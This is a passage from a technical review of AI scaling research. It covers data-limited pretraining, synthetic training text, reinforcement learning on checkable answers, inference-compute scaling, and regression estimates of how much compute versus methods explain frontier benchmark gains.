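Fitted curves from repeats of the main experiment, with up to 1.6 billion tokens, suggest that the saving would persist with more data. But each curve is fitted to results from four amounts of data, and a frontier model trains on thousands of times as much text.

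The Chinchilla formula, which treats the effects of data and model size as separate, also fails when models train on repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for having less data grows with model size, and that a formula linking data and model size fitted the results much better.

They also tested a method that gives the model a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, though it requires extra compute at each step.

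The experiments also showed that comparisons between methods can mislead when data is limited. At the usual weight decay, diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, seemed clearly better than ordinary ones, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion models' loss was 3.48 and the ordinary models' was 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had come from a poorly chosen weight decay in the ordinary models.

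### Synthetic text

Language models can also write training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on mixtures of web pages and text written by a 7-billion-parameter model. With larger amounts of data, replacing a third of the web text with rewritten pages let models reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages, and training on newly written textbook chapters alone was notably worse.

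Training text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version gave no further improvement and sometimes did worse. These tests only covered training models with a billion parameters on 5 billion tokens.

Rewriting can also help when real text is scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to the 200-million-token problem. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each document up to 32 times. Mixing in the rewrites had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64, and inserting explanations that connect each part of the original to the next raised it to 1.80.

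Some of this gain may come from distilling the Llama model, which was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, and a leading developer has no better-trained model to use as a teacher. But in earlier experiments, Kim's group trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was clearly better than the first, even though the generated text added no outside knowledge. Part of the benefit of synthetic text must therefore come from something other than a better teacher.

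Nobody has established whether synthetic text lowers the loss floor (the lowest loss a model could ever reach) or only helps the model reach it sooner. Kang and colleagues estimated that nearly every mixture with synthetic text has a lower floor than raw web text. But in the QualityPajama fits, from a team that overlaps with theirs, the mixture with two-thirds question-and-answer text has a higher floor than raw web text, 1.53 against 1.42.

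The published tests were also much smaller than frontier training runs. Kang's models had at most 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, and the projections suggested that a high share of synthetic text works less well for larger models.

Another worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it when they trained on rewritten pages, but their results with textbook-style text partly matched the theory's predictions. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, while the original warnings were about many rounds in which each model learns from the one before.

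## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further uses of compute

A language model can also generate its own training data by attempting problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. This kind of reinforcement learning doesn't require written solutions for the model to imitate.

### How a model learns from marked answers

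Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes 16 different answers to each of 48 maths problems.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the problem's average score from each answer's score. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so right answers get 1.5 and wrong ones get −0.5.
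4. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with positive results more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

The program marks only the final answer, so training favours any reasoning that tends to produce a correct one, including checking a step or starting again. Responses often get longer as a result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that training a 4-billion-parameter model this way doubled the average length of its responses to hard maths problems, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3 before training.

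Reinforcement learning changes the training design, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of imitating text. It is also a new use of compute. In most of Khatri's runs, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated answers, and the other 16 updated the model. At first, there was plenty of room to increase the compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for it, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Longer reasoning also takes more compute every time someone uses the model, and an answer 30 times as long takes at least 30 times as much.

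### How large an improvement reasoning models were

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much extra pretraining compute would match the gains from this training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used it to compare o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's advantage was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, centered around 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

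Ho and Berg think this gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests, though that depends on which estimate of the Transformer's gain one uses. This gain is about equal to the 9.6-fold estimate from Ho's earlier study, but far below the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the compute of a typical 2023 model.

Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. They were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. One likely reason is that developers have put a lot of effort into maths, where they can mark answers automatically. However, reasoning models did improve on some other open-ended or visual tests.

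Part of the gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and estimated that reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote about twice as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed was its base model.

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this difference. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and estimated what it would score if it wrote as little as Claude 3.5. The gains are in percentage points:

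| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

According to Ord, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long reasoning, so these shares don't mean that Claude 3.5 could have made most of the gain just by writing more. The contributions of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can't be separated cleanly, for the same reason that credit for progress can't be divided cleanly between the Transformer and added compute.

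### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the results of long reinforcement-learning runs from their early stages. They tracked the pass rate, the share of answers that were right, on 1,000 problems held out from training, and fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute, given the same starting model and training problems. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and A. B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

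Their largest run had a fitted B of 1.7. With that value, the model makes 2% of its total gain by a tenth of C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement happens within a hundredfold range of compute. The formula may not describe the start of training well, since the team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting it. Well past C_mid, ten times the compute removes about 98% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, leaving almost nothing to gain from the same model and problems, whereas under the power law for pretraining it removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

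The experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. For the largest run, the team fitted the sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours changed the power law's prediction to 0.74 but didn't change the sigmoid's. The team also fitted a larger mixture-of-experts model up to 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted its results up to 45,000.

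These are good predictions, but they extend the data by only a factor of two or three, and a curve that has started to flatten is easier to extend than one that is still climbing. The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

The team tested many design choices separately, in most cases by changing a basic recipe and fitting a new curve.

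| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Beat the 8B model's result with a sixth of its compute |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No faster |
| A different loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | Faster |
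| Writing answers continuously instead of in separate rounds | About the same | Much faster |
| Other ways of averaging the loss or scaling the rewards | Little change | Some change |
| More answers per problem but fewer problems | No clear change | No clear change |

Longer answers and larger batches gave worse results in short runs but better results in long ones, so a developer who picked the settings that did best early on would have chosen the wrong ones.

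Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within 0.02 of one another, about the difference they saw between repeated runs of the same recipe. Even reverting to the less precise arithmetic or the older loss function changed the ceiling little, though the older loss function learned more slowly. Some of the large improvements in the first experiments had probably come from fixing instabilities that other parts of the final recipe also prevented. The more precise arithmetic still helped in the larger model, however. A measured ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and better methods can raise it without extra compute.

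*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) concludes that returns to reinforcement learning depend on total compute and on how the base model and the set of problems interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured the base model's effect in chess, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

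For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At small budgets, extra pretraining helped more than extra reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining also helped a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text improve faster and reach higher scores during reinforcement learning.

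### When a straight line fits as well

The chess researchers didn't use the sigmoid, because most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened and so couldn't show where the ceiling was. They used a log-linear law instead:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so both formulas can fit the same data. With B = 1.7, the sigmoid reaches 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid, while the straight line tangent to it at C_mid reaches 79%. At ten times C_mid, the sigmoid reaches 98% and the line reaches an impossible 148%.

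Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws on a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted each law to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Within the fitted range, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear law. When 5,000 coding problems were added to the same maths problems, the model began to level off, and the log-linear predictions were increasingly too high. Predictions were reliable for maths tests but much less so for coding and planning.

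The team also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas approximate the true curve over a limited range. A good fit to either is therefore weak evidence about what happens outside that range. In particular, a log-linear fit can't show that pass rates will rise without limit, since no pass rate can exceed 100%.

How performance is measured also matters, as a study of reinforcement learning outside language shows. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games. Average game scores extrapolated poorly because points don't track learning smoothly. The team then used how often one agent outscored another to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held for runs up to 100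 times larger. But in one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the team argues against expecting scaling laws for every environment.

### Ord's comparison of training and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a much less efficient use of extra compute than longer reasoning. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it from about 33% to 66%.

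Ord describes the slope for reinforcement learning as almost exactly half the slope for inference. Compute is on a logarithmic axis, so half the slope means that compute must grow by twice as many powers of ten for the same improvement. Matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would then take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord's 10,000 is a round figure, and the percentages taken literally imply a multiple in the thousands. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute across the training of o1 and o3. At that rate, 60 points takes about 7,400 times the compute.

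Ord also compares successive models. The later model o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its results with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks. That comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord infers from the rule itself that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and other improvements could explain the difference.

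Ord also claims that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates that this improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more inference compute, then squares that figure to get 1,000,000. The calculation combines two rough ratios whose errors multiply, so its result is much less certain than the 10,000-fold figure.

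Ord's point about cost doesn't depend on the exact ratio. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord expected other companies to get perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability for little extra compute, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

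Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputes how much can be concluded from this. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and the charts' slopes are based on only a few points. Ord partly dealt with the missing numbers by finding a version that showed relative compute, but the small number of points remains a problem.

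A stronger objection is that the slope can change. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common older method. OpenAI had little reason to optimise efficiency when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so the slope for o1 may be a poor guide to later models. Khatri's experiments show that the training method affects the slope, but they were much smaller than OpenAI's runs and don't establish what slope a leading developer now gets.

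Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. The high cost of any fixed task is therefore temporary, but tasks that only the newest models can do remain expensive. Epoch AI adds that the trend may partly reflect small distilled models that do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

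### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the original model matches the trained model's score when each gets hundreds of attempts, the original could already find the solutions, but only rarely.

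Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, especially in maths, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. On a set of programming contests, adding coding problems to the maths training reversed the direction of the change.

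They also sorted each model's solutions by strategy, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 for the original model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

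Zhang and colleagues traced most of the improvement to a small share of the tokens in the answers. Training had raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, by itself raised accuracy to 13.2%.

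The original model could therefore carry out most of the work once something else made a few decisions for it. But those decisions may be the hard part, just as a chess master who picked one move in 25 for a beginner might supply most of the skill in the game. The borrowed tokens also affected everything written after them and nearly doubled the length of the answers.

The chess study found both effects in one system. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Larger models solved more puzzles on the first attempt, while the share they solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

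*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the parts of a task that the model can already do. This could work the same way as the jumps in scores on tests that require every token to be right. If a model can already do each of a problem's ten steps but gets each one right only 30% of the time, it almost never solves the whole problem, whereas at 90% per step it often does.

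The disagreement is therefore partly about how rare success must be before an ability counts as absent. Either way, reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining provides, because a model that never succeeds at anything gets no useful signal.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens than usual. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models. The models could submit many answers to each task, and when a session became too long, a summary replaced its earlier part.

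The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because the extensions differed greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Extension of the budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
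| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little only because the usual budget was already close to the limit. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, though McFadyen and colleagues set a low threshold for improvement, a gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

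On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally continued to improve. But the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Results on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam were mixed. In the cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of short hacking challenges. On a long simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

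Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks where the team could measure this, though the gains were concentrated in harder tasks on only four of them. Newer models also solved tasks more consistently on most benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found much earlier limits. They gave agents a mixed set of tools for searching, coding and other tasks, and told them to keep working whenever they tried to stop before using up a set budget. Most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each increase in context length helped up to 112,000 tokens, but going to 128,000 didn't. Agents sometimes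 lost correct answers they had found in shorter sessions. Having the agent summarise its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, could raise scores but didn't stop them levelling off.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they score answers differently. McFadyen's team gave credit if any submission was right, even when a later one was wrong, so their curves could never fall. Li's team scored only the result at the end of each session, so an agent that found a correct answer and then dropped it got no credit. When McFadyen's team counted only the first or last submission in the tests without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

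Giving an agent several separate attempts has a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that going from one attempt to four raised the chance of at least one correct answer by roughly half, but the agents often failed to identify the correct answer. GPT-5 was generally no better at choosing. Reliable checking can make extra attempts much more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't.

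## Statistical estimates of the share due to compute

The controlled experiments on architectures and data used a tiny fraction of a leading model's compute, so to find out what raised the scores of leading models, researchers have to analyze models that companies have already released. They use regression, which estimates how much a model's score tends to change with each factor while the other factors stay fixed.

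### One equation for 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They adjusted the scores so that guessing earns zero.

They then converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), because a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line past 100. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 88% has 2. Their equation is

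ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

β₀ is a constant, and the other terms divide up the differences between models:

| Term | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β·log₁₀(C) | Training compute | 0.79 for each tenfold increase |
| δ | Progress shared by all developers, by release period | 0.69 from the first period to the last |
| ν | A developer's lasting advantage over small developers | 0.28 for DeepSeek, 1.41 for Microsoft |
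| ε | Everything else about the individual model | Varies widely, even within one company |

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That takes a model from 30% to 49%, or from 90% to 95%.

Dividing any other term by β expresses it in compute. Shared progress of 0.69 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft's advantage is equivalent to about 60 times the compute and DeepSeek's to about 2.3 times. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 10th percentile of ε would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile, all else equal.

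### What raised the top score and what made a modest one cheaper

Mertens and colleagues applied the equation to two pairs of models. One pairs the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other pairs the first model from a major developer to score at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest later one to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

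| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold increases, and 3.7 × 0.79 gives the 2.9 in the table. The increase in compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 89%, more than GPT-4.5 achieved. Shared progress alone would have raised it to about 46%. Compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined gain from the two. This ratio is only illustrative. The decomposition that Mertens and colleagues report also includes the developer and the individual model.

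For the modest score, by contrast, the compute needed fell 50-fold. Using less compute would by itself have lowered the score, but shared progress and the developer's own methods made up the difference in roughly equal parts. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, though they don't publish the details.

When the same equation is fitted to the same models, compute explains most of the rise in the best score, while other factors explain all of the fall in the compute needed to reach a modest score. These findings are compatible because developers can use a better method either to get a higher score from a large training run or to match an earlier score with a smaller one.

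### Where "80 to 90%" comes from

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The exact figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Each is a share of that model's performance, not of the improvement between the two models, so it depends on the baseline from which performance is measured.

The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is counted from about 10^18 FLOP. Counting from 10^22 FLOP would change the shares to about 52% and 81%. The contribution of 2.9 to the improvement does not depend on the starting point, so it is the better measure of what compute added.

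Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. Like Ho and colleagues, Mertens and colleagues calculated this share with Shapley values, which are based on how much each factor improves the fit. Among major developers, compute's share was 45%. Developers' lasting advantages accounted for 14 to 18% in these two samples, and shared progress accounted for only a few per cent. The equation left 47% of the variation unexplained across all models and 36% among the major developers.

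Compute can explain most of the difference in one comparison and only a third of the variation in the other, just as age explains most of the height difference between a toddler and an adult but little of the variation within a school class. Many of the 809 models are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The team's token counts for 211 base models cover 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. Two versions of one base model have almost the same recorded compute, so compute can't explain why one scores higher.

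### How firm the frontier result is

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. For closed models like this one, Mertens and colleagues used estimates of size and training data from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that tracks language models. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is roughly eight times Mohri and colleagues' figure for the largest pretraining runs so far. If the lower figure is right and the slope stays the same, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2.

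An overestimate of compute would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient. The table's −1.3 for the individual model means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's models usually do, while Llama 2 70B did better than Meta's usually do. More than half of this penalty disappears with the lower compute figure, so some of it may come from a wrong estimate.

The slope is uncertain too. Its standard error is 0.19, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 1.2, and compute's contribution could be between 1.5 and 4.3. Among the major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half of their models and 0.47 for the larger half. The second figure seems more relevant to the frontier, although it comes from just 61 models. With the estimates from those models, compute adds 1.7 and shared progress 0.8. Compute would still provide about two thirds of their combined gain, but it would no longer account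 for the whole improvement by itself.

Shared progress is even harder to estimate. Its estimated effect is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute for the full sample, about 2-fold for the major developers and about 50-fold for their larger models. In the full sample, all of it had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024. Shared methods are unlikely to have stopped improving after that, so the term probably also reflects changes in which models people submitted to the leaderboard.

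#### Gains that grow with scale

The equation assumes that better methods multiply the value of compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting the slope change between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference of 0.16 was not statistically significant (standard error 0.19).

But that isn't strong evidence that there was no change. An extra 0.16 per tenfold increase adds up to 0.6 log-odds over 3.7 tenfold increases, nearly as much as the whole contribution of shared progress. If methods did become more valuable at scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest for the switch to Transformers, the equation counts part of their benefit as a return on compute.

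Whitfill's objection to Ho's estimate also applies here, because developers with better methods may choose to train larger models. The developer term corrects for this only if a developer's advantage stays constant over the period.

#### Post-training and teachers

Mertens and colleagues count fine-tuning tokens where developers report them, but most developers don't. They also leave out the compute that went into a teacher model, and they list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. Gains from distillation therefore count toward the developer's methods in their equation.

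This matters a great deal for the 50-fold fall, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOP is enough for only about 100 billion tokens at Minitron's size, so it leaves out the original's training. Nvidia trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, several times as much as Flan-UL2's training took. Minitron took little compute to make only because Nvidia already had the larger model.

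#### One test, ending in March 2025

MMLU-Pro mainly tests knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues found that post-training improves reasoning much more than knowledge. A different test could therefore give compute a smaller share. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, compute still accounted for most of frontier performance, but its share no longer grew over time, going from 75% in the first period to 73% in the last. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold.

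The team left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on how much compute they used when answering. Including them made progress at the frontier look less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The regression's data ended when reasoning models had only just begun to appear, so it mostly describes the period before them. Since the first ones came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

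### Many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers a longer period and includes reasoning models. Single benchmarks are too short-lived for this, since early models score near zero on hard ones and recent models score near the maximum on easy ones. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, instead joined 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

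score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts log-odds into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

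On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. A single score doesn't capture every difference in ability. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

To separate compute from methods, the researchers used a second formula, in which F is training compute:

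C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimates of k within three generations of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. Models in the same generation were compared because they use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Given that value of k, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

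The range around this estimate is enormous, from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because k differs between generations. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Other approaches in the same study also disagree:

- Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute.
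- A regression on compute and release date together gives about 20-fold, but it has trouble telling apart two things that rose at the same time.
- Looking directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute gives anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

Direct comparisons between models are especially sensitive to which model reached a given level of performance first. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold. A more sensible conclusion is that Grok 4 used much more compute than was needed to reach that level.

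The main estimate excludes distilled models, but including them changes the result only slightly, to about fivefold. Developers rarely disclose distillation, however, and the researchers mention that even a leading model such as o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

These figures also give a second estimate of what raised the frontier. If methods alone add about 0.3 a year and the frontier rises by 0.55, methods account for slightly more than half of the gain and compute for the rest. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from somewhat different sets of models. The study's range for methods, 0.1 to 0.5 a year, would put compute's share between about 10% and 80%. Mertens's results are near the top of that range. Compute probably accounts for a large part of the gain, but the claim that it accounts for nearly all of it rests on one analysis, mostly of models that predate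 reasoning training.

### Why falling prices measure something else

People often cite falling prices as evidence that methods are improving quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

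This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. It depends on how many operations the model needs per token, how many tokens it writes, what the chips cost to run and how much profit the seller takes. Any of these can fall without training becoming more efficient. Qwen3-1.7B took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3, but it needs about a hundredth as many operations to produce each token. If the two did equally well on some test, the cost of running a model that achieves that score would have fallen about a hundredfold without any saving in training compute.

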